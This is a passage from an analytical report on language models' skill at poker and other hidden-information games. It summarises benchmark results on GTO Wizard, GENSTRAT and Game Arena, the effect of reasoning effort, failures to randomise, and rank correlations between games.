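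| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | −107.9 | 9.1 | $15 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | $403 |

Raising GPT-5.3's reasoning effort from high to extra-high more than tripled the cost and improved the result by 2.1 bb/100. The standard error of that difference is about 4.9 bb/100, so the extra reasoning may have helped a little or not at all.

Going from no reasoning to a lot of it made a much bigger difference. Provost and colleagues ran the full GPT-5.4 both ways. It lost 57.5 bb/100 without reasoning, about as much as the program that folds whenever it can, and 17.8 with extra-high effort. The improvement of about 40 is five times its standard error, which makes it the clearest evidence in the benchmark that reasoning helps a language model at poker. Comparing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.4 Mini would be a misleading way to measure this effect, because Mini is a smaller model as well as one that played without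 reasoning.

GPT-4o lost far less than GPT-4, without any lengthy reasoning. GPT-5.4 improved on GPT-4o, but nearly all of that improvement disappears if GPT-5.4 has to answer without reasoning. Reasoning does not guarantee better play, however, since Grok 4 spent a total of 315 hours reasoning and did no better than GPT-4o.

Newer models have continued the trend slowly. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested two of them against the same program in April and May 2026. GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort lost 13.2 bb/100, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. As of June 2026, no language model had yet won, according to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates later models at poker, but only against other language models.

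These losses are close to Slumbot's 19.4, so on this measure the best language models have roughly caught up with the champion program of 2018. But GTO Wizard AI doesn't look for its opponents' weaknesses, so the measure doesn't show how much the models would lose to an opponent that did. Moravčík and colleagues found that programs from the same competition as Slumbot could lose more than 300 bb/100 to such an opponent.

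### Misread cards and missing ranges

Some of the models' errors have little to do with strategy. GPT-5.3 at extra-high effort misread about 2% of its hands, mostly by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. In one hand it had the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades, which the benchmark writes as "Qd9s". The model called this "Q9s", poker shorthand for a queen and a nine of the same suit, and so overrated the hand. The second card is a spade in all five examples of this error that Provost and colleagues print, so the confusion may arise partly because "s" can mean either "spade" or "suited".

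Other misreadings are worse. Li and colleagues report a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four, with 5-4-3-4-3 on the table. It had a full house, but the model misidentified its cards as a king and a queen and described the hand as "complete air", meaning worthless.

Provost and colleagues found that the models try to get the most out of the hand they hold and don't seem to consider the range of hands they might have held, which is the strategic fault that Kubíček and Lisý illustrate with the two kings. For instance, when GPT-5.3 faces an opening raise, it raises again with only its very best hands and calls with almost all the others. An opponent who notices this can fold mediocre hands whenever GPT-5.3 raises again, just as the caller in the one-bet game can fold to a bettor who never bluffs. The models also vary their play much less than the program does, nearly always taking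 the same action with the same hand.

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) attributes the lack of mixing to the models' training text. Forum posts and coaching examples tend to discuss one memorable hand and recommend one action for it, and they rarely cover how a player should divide all her possible hands between betting and checking. A model trained on such text can explain bluffing fluently but still bluff too often or too rarely.

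Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, describe three faults in the written reasoning of older and smaller models playing Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em. The models relied on rules of thumb instead of game theory. They also got facts wrong. GPT-4o, for example, reasoned that it should fold a king and a ten because the hand was weak, although the hand's average share of the pot was about 60%. Finally, some models acted against their own conclusions. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, concluded that it should fold a ten and a three, then raised.

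Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini grade 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2. In Leduc hold'em, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored 1.80 for game-theoretic reasoning, compared with 0.98 for GPT-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason at length. On factual accuracy, o4-mini scored slightly lower, 1.56 against 1.73. The samples are small, and GPT-4.1-mini was grading its own reasoning as well as o4-mini's. If the pattern is real, longer reasoning improved the game-theoretic arguments but not their factual accuracy.

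### Two kinds of mistake

Provost and colleagues divide poker mistakes into two types. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never includes and that loses money even against an equilibrium opponent. A frequency mistake is an action that equilibrium play includes but the player chooses too often or too rarely.

A bettor can make both kinds of mistake in the one-bet game. Checking a winning card is a value mistake, because it earns him 1 when betting would have earned 1.5 on average. AIVAT would score that hand at 0.25 instead of 0.75. Never bluffing is a frequency mistake, but an equilibrium caller doesn't punish it, so AIVAT would give him a perfect 0.75 on every hand.

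GTO Wizard AI does not adjust to its opponents, so the benchmark detects only value mistakes, which are actions that are wrong against any good player. GPT-5.3 lost 16 bb/100, but an opponent who knew its strategy could win at least that much, and possibly many times more. The benchmark also cannot show whether thinking improved GPT-5.4's bluffing frequencies. Thinking gained GPT-5.4 40 bb/100 by helping it avoid value mistakes, which is also how thinking helps a chess player.

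A test of how often a model would take each action must either ask it for probabilities or pit it against an opponent who exploits its frequencies. Wang and colleagues asked language models in eight configurations how often a player should take each action with a given hand, and compared the answers with those of a poker solver, a program that computes near-equilibrium strategies. The models' answers were 0.211 away from the solver's on a measure where 0 is a perfect match. The models named the solver's most frequent action 57.2% of the time.

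Wang and colleagues then gave the models short written rules, which they had distilled from more than 250 million solver decisions. The distance fell to 0.100 and the agreement rose to 76.1%. This improvement depended largely on the solver, because its analysis of the hand determined which rule the model saw. The models could evidently use advice about frequencies, but the test doesn't show that they could have worked out that advice themselves.

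### Bluffing in Liar's Poker

Liar's Poker, a game that Wall Street traders used to play with the serial numbers on dollar bills, exposes frequency mistakes more directly. Each player holds some secret digits. Players take turns bidding on how many times a digit appears across all hands, such as "four 2s", and each must bid higher or challenge. When everyone else has challenged, the bidder can raise his own bid once. If he doesn't, the players count the digits, and the bidder wins a unit from each opponent if he was right or pays each a unit if he was wrong.

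In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network, Solly, to play simplified versions of the game, using a self-play method from the Stratego program DeepNash. Solly doesn't search during play. In a two-player version where each player holds three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3, Solly played 1,000 hands against each of two OpenAI models, winning 60% against GPT-4.1 and 55% against o3, a reasoning model. A program trained to exploit Solly won 56% of their hands, so Solly's own play was far from perfect.

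OpenAI's o3 did better than GPT-4.1 at calculating. It worked out the expected value of its bids, while GPT-4.1 was vague about the odds and never raised its own bid after a challenge. But both models bid predictably from the digits they held and generally assumed the opponent's bids were honest. Dewey and colleagues found no sign in o3's reasoning that it looked for patterns in the opponent's earlier play or thought about how a bluff now might affect later hands. The two models differ in more than their reasoning, so the five-point gap isn't purely an effect of reasoning.

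Dewey and colleagues also seated two copies of o3 at a table with Solly. The copy that bid directly after the other won 15 units per 100 rounds, while the other copy lost 12 and Solly lost 3. The researchers explain that each copy's bids revealed its digits. The copy that bid second played as if the first wasn't bluffing, which was correct. A human who noticed the habit could have profited in the same way.

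### Memory and models of the opponent

Exploiting a predictable opponent requires remembering how that opponent has played. Most poker tests of language models prevent this by treating each hand separately. In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) instead ran 20 sessions in which three copies of Claude Sonnet played 100 hands in a row. In half of the sessions, the models could keep written notes between hands. Half of the sessions with notes and half of those without included a poker strategy guide.

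Agents with notes began by giving their opponents labels such as "aggressive player", usually within the first seven hands. They then made predictions and guessed what the others thought of them. One agent noted that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn" (the third betting round). Later, holding a nine and a six, it raised him three times until he folded.

Lin and Hou distinguish ordinary bluffs from bluffs that an agent makes because it expects a particular opponent to fold. Ordinary bluffs occurred in 14% to 25% of hands in every group. Bluffs aimed at a particular opponent occurred in 18.2% of hands when the agents had both notes and the guide, in 11.6% when they had only notes, and never when they had no notes.

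Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this kind of opponent modelling. However, the difference they found between agents with and without memory is partly built into the experiment, because they graded the agents' understanding of one another from their notes and did not allow the agents without memory to write any. The grader was Claude Sonnet, the same model as the players, although GPT-4o agreed with its grades in about 80% of a sample.

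The agents may also have learned little about their opponents. Lin and Hou checked 56 of the labels against how the opponents had actually played, and 55.4% had the correct direction, which is not significantly better than guessing. Stronger labels did tend to go to players who differed more from the average. But all three players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to find. Agents with notes followed a standard cautious-but-aggressive opening strategy 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents without them. Lin and Hou interpret this as deliberate exploitation of particular opponents, but they don't show that it won money from those opponents.

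*Poker Arena* (2026) uses a stricter measure of opponent reading. Half of the score depends on whether the agent plays differently against different opponents, and half on how specific its comments about them are. A model that writes perceptive notes but doesn't adjust its play can't earn full marks.

### Giving the model a solver or a rulebook

Training a language model to reason like a professional has worked less well than giving it tools. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 5,000 examples of expert reasoning and then rewarded it for actions that a solver preferred. In Leduc hold'em, its score for game-theoretic reasoning rose from 0.95 to 1.93 out of 2, higher than o4-mini's, but its score for factual accuracy rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. The trained model still lost 34 chips in 100 games against CFR+, a fast version of counterfactual regret minimisation,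 down from 68.5 before training.

Their other system, ToolPoker, trains the same model to query a solver for the best action and for figures such as the chance of winning. It lost only 3 chips to CFR+ in Leduc hold'em and 5 to a similar program in limit hold'em. A hundred games is a small sample, but the result is unsurprising because the solver now chooses the actions, and the language model only has to call it correctly and explain the answer.

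A model can also write a poker program before the game starts. The program can avoid misreading its cards and can handle ranges and random choices exactly. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues gave models five rounds to write and improve a program, then entered the programs in six-player tournaments. Claude 4 Sonnet's program came first. The better models' programs mostly played a balanced or aggressive game, while the weaker models' programs were more defensive. The results rank the programs only against one another, and they depend on programming skill as well as poker skill.

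PokerSkill, a system by Li and colleagues, uses ordinary software to do much of the preparation for each decision. The software reads the cards, classifies the hand and the betting so far, and looks up relevant advice in a library written by experienced players. It also tracks bets against a limit for each hand, such as one or two bets for a middling hand. The language model then makes the final decision, choosing from the few actions that remain.

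| Player | Ordinary prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| The rules alone, without a model | not applicable | −13.2 |

The rules alone lost as much as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together lost less than half as much. Li and colleagues suggest that the models know the principles of poker but often apply the wrong one to a given hand. This may explain the improvement, but PokerSkill also prevents misread cards and rules out bad actions, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. The rules-only version is also weaker than it needed to be, because it always takes the first action on an unranked list. Since the opponent was again GTO Wizard AI, the improvement consists of fewer value mistakes.

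### Is the remaining fault in reasoning or in knowledge?

The blogger weyxie, in *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute*, argues that nothing is wrong with the models' reasoning. Weyxie tested three Anthropic models on toy games based on poker's last betting round. All three played badly without reasoning. When allowed to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 came close to equilibrium from first principles, even as the games became more complicated, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 still did poorly. In weyxie's view, models play worse at real poker because they lack expertise in it and their training texts are confusing.

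The test's advantage over the GTO Wizard benchmark is that it measured how much the models' strategies would lose to a best response, so it could detect frequency mistakes. The models also had to find the best response to a fixed strategy. But the post is a short note that gives no figures and doesn't describe the games or say how many there were, so readers can't tell what it means by "close to equilibrium". At most, it gives reason to expect that a strong model with time to think can solve something like the one-bet game, where the calculation fits on a page.

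Knowing what a solver would usually do is not enough to play poker well. In an older experiment, *PokerBench*, Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues collected 11,000 poker situations in which the solver's strategy clearly favoured one action. GPT-4 chose the right action and bet size in 53.55% of them. A small Llama model, trained on similar situations, did so in 78.26%. Yet GPT-4 won by 22.2 bb/100 when the two played 1,000 hands. The match was short, but Zhuang and colleagues identified one cause of the result. GPT-4 often made a type of bet that good players avoid. The Llama model had hardly seen this bet in training and had not learned how to work out new answers, and GPT-4 won every hand in which it made the bet.

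Other evidence suggests that large models have a good deal of poker knowledge but trouble calculating with it. In *Abstraction Agent* (Li and Huang, 2026), a language model named the features that matter in a hand, such as how close it is to the best possible hand, and scored every hand on them. A program then grouped similar hands into buckets, and a solver computed the strategy. In two late-stage poker situations with 100 buckets, the resulting strategies were up to 62% less exploitable than those from a standard grouping by expected hand strength. The method also beat a simple ranking of hands in a betting game Li and Huang invented, so the model wasn't only reproducing poker material from its training data.

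Reasoning and knowledge are hard to separate in poker, because much of what an expert knows is the result of earlier computation. Professionals spend months memorising tables, many produced by solvers, of which hands to raise, call or fold. PokerSkill gives a language model the results of such computation. Dewey and colleagues similarly showed several newer models Solly's recommended probabilities before each decision in Liar's Poker. All of these models had lost to Solly without the advice, and most did better with it. GPT-5.4's thinking also fell from 4,049 tokens (word fragments) per decision to 932.

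A language model without such help has to work out its strategy during play. In a toy game, it can go through every hand that either player might hold. Texas hold'em has far too many hands for that, and more cards are still to come, so written reasoning can cover only a small part of the calculation that DeepStack does in a few seconds. More thinking has clearly reduced the models' value mistakes. Small, new games, such as freshly generated card games, make it easier to test whether more thinking also corrects the models' action frequencies, because these games can be solved exactly and have no strategy guides.

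## Newly generated card games: the effect of a larger thinking budget

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) tested 12 language models on 50 card games that did not exist when the models were trained. All are two-player, zero-sum games with hidden hands. A program generated their rules at random, starting from toy poker games such as Kuhn and Leduc and adding auctions, simultaneous moves, secret roles and chances to peek at cards.

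The program tried 12,351 designs and kept the 2,000 that passed automatic checks. It rejected a game, for example, if one seat won more than 65% of the time when both players moved at random. The researchers then picked 50 games that differed from one another as much as possible. The models played over 40,000 matches, each a single deal. Pairs of models played every deal twice, swapping seats, so neither could benefit from better cards.

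In an earlier benchmark, *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (Verma, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 won 31–36% of their games against trained opponents, while models without lengthy reasoning, such as GPT-4o, won 7–9%. That benchmark compared different models, whereas GENSTRAT also tests the same model with more and with less thinking.

### An eight-card game

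One game in the paper uses only the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and get three cards. Players with certain hands get a secret role and see a random card from the other player's hand. Alice gets a role if her cards are all of one suit, and Bob gets one if he has at least two clubs or three hearts.

The players then bet any amount. If both still have more than 3 chips, they can risk a chip for another peek before they take the last two cards and bet again, this time with bets of 1 chip. Depending on the cards, they may then have to choose simultaneously between "Press", "Hold" and "Bluff", or get the chance to swap a random card. The higher total wins the pot. A king counts 13 but has a penalty of 3, so it is worth the same as a ten. A pair of jacks earns a bonus of 3, which makes it worth 25, one more than a pair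 of queens.

Suppose Alice holds three hearts. Four of the five cards she can't see are clubs, so Bob must have at least two clubs. That gives him a role, so he has seen one of her cards. Alice could work this out with a few lines of reasoning about the rules, but knowing poker would not help her.

### What makes a game hard

Shadarevian and colleagues score each game on five axes of complexity. State space is the number of different situations a player can face. Information is how much a player loses by ignoring its own cards. Opponent dependence is how much the relative value of two actions depends on the other side's strategy. Precision is how much a player loses by taking a neighbouring action, such as the next bet size, instead of the best one. Temporal contingency is how much the relative value of actions depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds. This last score reflects unseen cards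 as well as the need to plan, so a game that consists of one guess about a hidden coin would get the highest possible score even though it requires no planning.

GPT-6 Astra rated highest, at 0.72 chips per game above the average, and Llama 3.3 70B lowest, at 2.56 below it. These ratings are based on the difference between the two players' final stacks, so one chip changing hands counts as two. The gap between the six best models and the three weakest was about 1.9 chips wider in the top third of games by temporal contingency than in the bottom third. The gap narrowed in games where the best action depended more on the opponent. Much of the weak models' difficulty was with basic play. Deals in which they held weak hands accounted for 56% of their deficit, and the single error that lost them the most chips was calling a bet with a weak hand.

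A model might still do well by recognising that the games are based on poker. To check this, Shadarevian and colleagues generated ten new games and predicted each model's strength before play. The predicted and actual orders had a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. In ten card games without betting, the correlation with the original ranking was 0.83. They also built six very different games, including a market, a contract negotiation and a board game with a partly hidden map. The correlations ranged from 0.66 to 0.88 for single games and reached 0.95 when the results were pooled.

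The models' general quality doesn't fully explain this agreement. LMArena, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, had a correlation of only 0.72 with the pooled results. Individual models still did better in some games than in others. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game but between sixth and eighth in the three new card games. In the negotiation, stronger models claimed more for themselves, but their advantage in increasing the total value of the deal was less consistent.

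Models that are good at one game with hidden information thus tend to be good at others, including games no model had seen before. The rankings can't show how much of that skill comes from thinking during play.

### More thinking on the same deals

Shadarevian and colleagues ran a controlled test of a larger thinking budget on four model families. A low-effort and a high-effort version of each model played the same deals against the same opponents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the middle-ranked Gemma 4 31B. The test produced 260 pairs of results.

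| Model family | Gain from high effort (chips per game) | 95% interval | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 |

Models won more chips at high effort in every family, by about 0.29 on average if every pair counts equally. That would be a useful gain, since only 0.40 chips separate Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Gemma 4 31B in the overall ranking. But even if the extra thinking made no difference, all four results would be positive one time in 16.

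The one significant result is weaker than it looks because Gemini 3.1 Pro's 30 pairs come from only three games. The researchers calculated the interval by resampling those games, so it can't extend beyond the lowest and highest of the three averages. It shows that the gain was similar in those games but provides very little evidence about the other 47.

The other intervals are too wide to support firm conclusions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have gained more than a chip per game or lost a little, and distinguishing a gain of 0.37 from chance would require roughly four times as much data. We also can't conclude from these results that one family benefits more than another. An earlier version of the paper reported 620 pairs, with gains of 0.21 to 0.53 and two significant results. The researchers have since dropped matches on nine of the games because the models had received a different variant of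 the rules.

"Low effort" also means different things for different models. For the Claude and GPT models it was a smaller budget, while for the Gemini models the setting turned a thinking mode on or off. In full-sized poker, GPT-5.4 gained far more from having any reasoning than GPT-5.3 gained from a further increase, so comparing thinking with no thinking may well give different results from comparing a larger budget with a smaller one.

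A similar test in noughts and crosses gave a much clearer result. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), GPT-5 mini made the best move 75.8% of the time at low effort and 92.2% at high effort, where it wrote about five times as much. Noughts and crosses has no hidden cards, but it also has no luck, and the researchers graded every move. A chip margin depends on a whole deal, so a slightly better decision often doesn't change it. The difference between the two results may therefore be due to the measurement as much as to the hidden information.

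### Hands, plans and opponents

Two further experiments help show what the models' reasoning is useful for. In one, the model played against a fixed program that Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemma 4 31B had written in advance. Sometimes the model received the program and a plain description of its strategy, and sometimes only the rules. Knowing the strategy improved its result by 0.72 chips per game (interval 0.19 to 1.30).

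For five games they had solved exactly, the researchers could compare these results with the best possible response. On a scale where 0 is the worst response and 1 the best, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.02 and 1.01 when they knew the strategy (luck can push a score above 1). Without that knowledge, they scored between 0.7 and 0.85. Llama 3.3 scored 0.53 with or without it. The strong models could evidently calculate how to exploit a strategy once they knew it, but a player has very little chance to learn it from one deal.

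In the other experiment, an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded the models' written reasoning behind 9,778 moves from 0 to 3 for its use of the player's own hand, its planning and its attention to the opponent. Each extra point for reasoning about the hand was associated with 1.15 more chips in games where private cards matter most than in other games. Each extra point for planning was associated with 0.93 more chips in games with the most temporal contingency than in other games. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such pattern. Three other judges, including models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gave the same overall result.

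These are correlations, and Shadarevian and colleagues point out that a model is likely to discuss its hand at length when the hand decides the deal. The result also depends on how one measures the games, since neither link was statistically significant with the six axes from the earlier version of the paper.

A model also does not necessarily act on what it writes. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) had three small open models play five games, including Kuhn and Leduc poker. At each decision they asked for a move and then, separately, for the probability of each thing the opponent might be hiding. The move was a best response to the model's stated belief 39–53% of the time, compared with 36–38% expected by chance. The best models in GENSTRAT are far stronger, so their moves may fit their reasoning better.

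A model can reason soundly about an opponent and still lose chips if it starts from the wrong assumption about how that opponent plays. In one three-card game, both players know who holds the queen, and the other player has a jack or a king. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 both worked out the equilibrium, in which a player with the jack bluffs 9 times in 13. GPT-6 Astra then bluffed against Llama 3.3 and lost six chips each time, because Llama 3.3 always called with the queen. GPT-5.4 folded its queens. Folding is no better than calling against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, but it was correct here because almost no player in the tournament was bluffing. Neither model had any record of its opponent's earlier play on which to base its assumption.

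### Faultless moves without randomising

Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games, 26 of them exactly and one almost exactly. Ten models then played against the equilibrium strategy. The leading models broke even, and the three weakest lost almost a chip per deal.

The researchers also measured the regret of 66,306 decisions in 24 of the solved games. Regret is how many chips an action gives up compared with the best available action, if both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action with zero regret 99% of the time. For most of the other leading models, that share fell to between 87% and 95% in the hardest third of these games.

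Shadarevian and colleagues also gave each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium strategy randomises. The strongest models nearly always gave the same answer, usually the action that the equilibrium strategy plays more often. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of the situations. GPT-5.4 came closest to the equilibrium proportions.

A player can have zero regret without randomising. In the one-bet game, for example, a bettor who never bluffs has zero regret against an equilibrium caller. Like the GTO Wizard benchmark, regret detects value mistakes but not wrong bluffing frequencies.

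More thinking doesn't seem to correct the frequencies. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told models to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. Qwen3.8's choice frequencies were off by an average of 9.1 percentage points when it answered at once and 18.4 points when it reasoned first. With reasoning, Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 picked the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies to prompts with unequal probabilities. Access to a random number generator cut the average error of all six models in the study to 3 points or less.

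Foster also had the models play a version of Matching Pennies. In the replies he read, Gemma 4 always calculated the equilibrium probabilities and then argued for a single action. In one reply, it wrote that equilibrium play would mean flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one". *Failure to Mix* (2025) describes the same gap between working out a mixed strategy and carrying it out.

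### What predictability costs

In GENSTRAT's solved games, failing to randomise exposed the models to only small losses. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent who knew how a model plays in situations that call for randomising could gain about 0.02 chips per deal against GPT-6 Astra, 0.06 against the leading models on average and 0.13 against the weakest.

These figures may understate the models' full exploitability. They are calculated as if the model followed the equilibrium everywhere else, so they leave out anything an opponent could win from its other mistakes. GPT-6 Astra seems to make such mistakes rarely, but most of the other leading models make them in at least 5% of decisions in the hardest solved games. The estimates are also based on ten answers per situation, and for some Google models those ten answers were identical because the random seed was fixed.

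A player who always does the same thing with the same hand can still be hard to predict, because the opponent can't see the hand. In the one-bet game, suppose half the losing cards are red and half are black. A bettor who bluffs with every red loser and checks with every black one never randomises. He still bluffs with half his losers, as the equilibrium requires, so the caller can't exploit him.

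Matching Pennies has no private cards, and being predictable is much more harmful there. In one of Foster's versions, a player wins by matching the opponent's choice, and one of the matches pays eight times the basic prize. In equilibrium the player should still choose each action half the time, because the opponent's prizes haven't changed. When they reasoned, all six models chose the action with the large prize at least 95% of the time. The opponent gets 2 units for a mismatch and 1 for a match, so an opponent who expects this can earn almost 2 units per round, compared with 1.5 in equilibrium.

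Despite GENSTRAT's small figures, language models may therefore still be highly exploitable in full-scale poker, where players can bet 200 big blinds in a single hand. The figures do show that giving the same answer every time is not enough to make a model easy to beat. Computing a full best response would show how exploitable the models are in full-scale poker, but Lisý and Bowling explain in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that this is feasible only for the simplest forms of the game.

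The 23 unsolved games in GENSTRAT present the same problem, since most are too large to solve on one machine. They include the games where the models' performance differs most, so GPT-6 Astra's 99% comes from the easier part of the benchmark. In the unsolved games, matches between models are the only measure of how well a model plays.

The models also had no chance to exploit each other's habits, because each match was a single deal and they carried no memory from one match to the next. Foster notes that outside a tournament, an opponent could learn a model's habits from one copy and use them against other copies. The 50 card games involve no conversation either, so a player could mislead an opponent only through its bets and moves.

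## The same models in chess, poker and eight other games

The 50 card games in GENSTRAT all hide information, so they can't show whether the best chess models are also the best card players. Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, makes that comparison possible. By 11 November 2026, 39 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had played 147,015 matches there across ten games. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* rates each model separately for every game it played.

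### Five open games and five with something hidden

Chess, checkers, Four in a Row (a version of Connect Four), Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action are the five games with perfect information. In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing lines between dots, and a player who completes a square scores it and moves again. In Lines of Action, each player tries to connect all their pieces into one group.

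The other five games have hidden information. The poker is heads-up no-limit hold'em, played in matches of 100 hands. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two sides of a board with a chain of stones. Players can't see an opponent's stone until they try to place one of their own in the same spot. In Bargaining, two players divide some books, hats and basketballs. Each knows only its own values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

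The last two are team games, with two copies of one model on each side. In Word Association, which resembles the party game Codenames, one copy is shown which words on a grid belong to its team and gives one-word clues, and the other copy guesses. In the Coin Game, the two copies collect coins on a board that the other team can't see. Each copy has a different preferred colour, and the two can't talk to each other.

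The ratings use the Elo scale. The lowest-rated model in each game gets 0, so the last column also shows the gap between the best and worst models.

| Game | What a player can't see | Highest-rated model | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | nothing | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 |
| Checkers | nothing | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,375 |
| Lines of Action | nothing | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,274 |
| Four in a Row | nothing | Gemini 4 Carbon | 995 |
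| Dots and Boxes | nothing | Claude Fable 5.2 | 907 |
| Word Association | the team's words (guesser only) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 706 |
| Dark Hex | the opponent's stones | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 544 |
| Coin Game | the other team's board | GPT-5.5 | 514 |
| Poker | the opponent's cards | GPT-6 Astra | 439 |
| Bargaining | the opponent's values | Gemini 4 Carbon | 317 |

In most games, two models played each other up to 40 times, and each model played in both seats. The limit was 80 in Four in a Row and Bargaining and 200 in poker. The organisers stopped scheduling matches between two models once it was clear which was stronger, which cut the number of matches by about 60%. Poker still accounted for 72.5% of the $1.4 million bill, because a 100-hand match requires about 258 decisions from each side.

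Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six games and second in Dark Hex and the Coin Game. Its one failure was in Dots and Boxes, an open-board game, where it finished last of all 39 models and wrote an average of 46,326 tokens per turn, more than twice as many as any other model. It may have hit a limit on answer length, but the researchers give no explanation.

The poker results stop on 8 October and cover only 28 of the 39 models. They leave out the top three on the combined leaderboard, Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, so any comparison between chess and poker excludes the models with the newest gains in reasoning. All 39 models played Bargaining, where Gemini 4 Carbon came first, Claude Fable 5.2 third and Gemini 4 Argon fifth.

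### Why the poker ratings are close together

The best and worst models are about 1,650 Elo points apart in chess and 440 apart in poker. An Elo gap measures how reliably the better player wins a match, which depends on how long the match is. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show that skill matters less in poker or that the models differ less in how well they play it.

Suppose one model beats another by an average of 20 big blinds per 100 hands, four times the margin that professionals consider sizeable, and luck has a standard deviation of 100 big blinds over 100 hands. The better model then wins only about 58% of 100-hand matches, a gap of 55 Elo points. Over 10,000 hands, its expected lead grows to 2,000 big blinds, while the standard deviation grows only to 1,000. It then wins about 98% of matches, and the gap rises to about 650 points even though neither model plays any differently.

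As in GENSTRAT, the models play the same cards again with the seats swapped. But each match counts as a single win or loss, however many chips the winner gains, so the ratings leave out most of the information in the 100 hands.

The size of the gap also depends on which models take part. Gemini 3.5 Flash finished 187 points below the next-lowest model in poker. Without it, the poker ratings would span about 250 points.

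Luck keeps the poker ratings close together, but they are still fairly accurate because the models played 29,932 matches. For most models, the 95% interval extends about 13 points either side of the rating. The ratings are precise enough to establish the broad order, but not the order of the models in 5th to 12th place, which are within 25 points of one another.

### How well the rankings agree

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* combines all ten games into one leaderboard but doesn't measure how well the rankings in different games agree. The correlations below were calculated for this report from the paper's published ratings.

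Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Calculating it for chess and poker starts with ranking the 28 models that played poker from 1 to 28 in each game, then squaring the difference between each model's two ranks. Six of the models serve as examples.

| Model | Chess rank | Poker rank | Difference | Squared |
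|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 6 | 11 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 27 | 12 | 15 | 225 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 27 | 22 | 484 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | 28 | 24 | 576 |

Over all 28 models, the squared differences add up to 2,412. The correlation is then

1 − 6 × 2,412 ÷ (28 × (28² − 1)) = 0.34.

A model's rank in chess only weakly predicts its rank in poker. The correlation between checkers and poker ranks is slightly higher, at 0.40. On their own, these figures suggest that strength at perfect-information games carries over poorly to a game with hidden cards.

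But the models' results in chess and checkers, both perfect-information games, have a correlation of only 0.57. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranks 3rd of the 28 models in checkers and 17th in chess. So a weak correlation between two games doesn't have to come from hidden information.

Chess and checkers are less correlated than most pairs of open-board games. The average correlation across the ten pairs of these games is 0.67, ranging from 0.49 for chess with Dots and Boxes to 0.84 for Four in a Row with Dots and Boxes. Poker's average correlation with the same five games is 0.41, and that gap still needs explaining.

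Much of the difference between the chess and poker results comes from two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are near the top in chess and at the bottom in poker. They contribute 1,060 of the 2,412 in the calculation above. Without them, the correlation between chess and poker is 0.58, while the correlation between chess and checkers stays at 0.57. Poker's average correlation with the five open-board games rises from 0.41 to 0.57.

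It is not clear that these two models should be left out. Removing the models that fit worst will raise almost any correlation, and the purpose of the comparison is to find cases like a strong chess model that plays poker badly. But Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only about half as much to GTO Wizard AI as Grok 4 did, so its second-to-last place here is surprising. Something in the way Game Arena presents poker may not suit it. Overall, the correlation between chess and poker appears weak to moderate, and it depends heavily on these two models.

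The other games with hidden information are a better test. The table shows how closely the results in each match those in chess, in checkers and, on average, in all five open-board games.

| Game | Chess | Checkers | Average of five open-board games |
|---|---|---|---|
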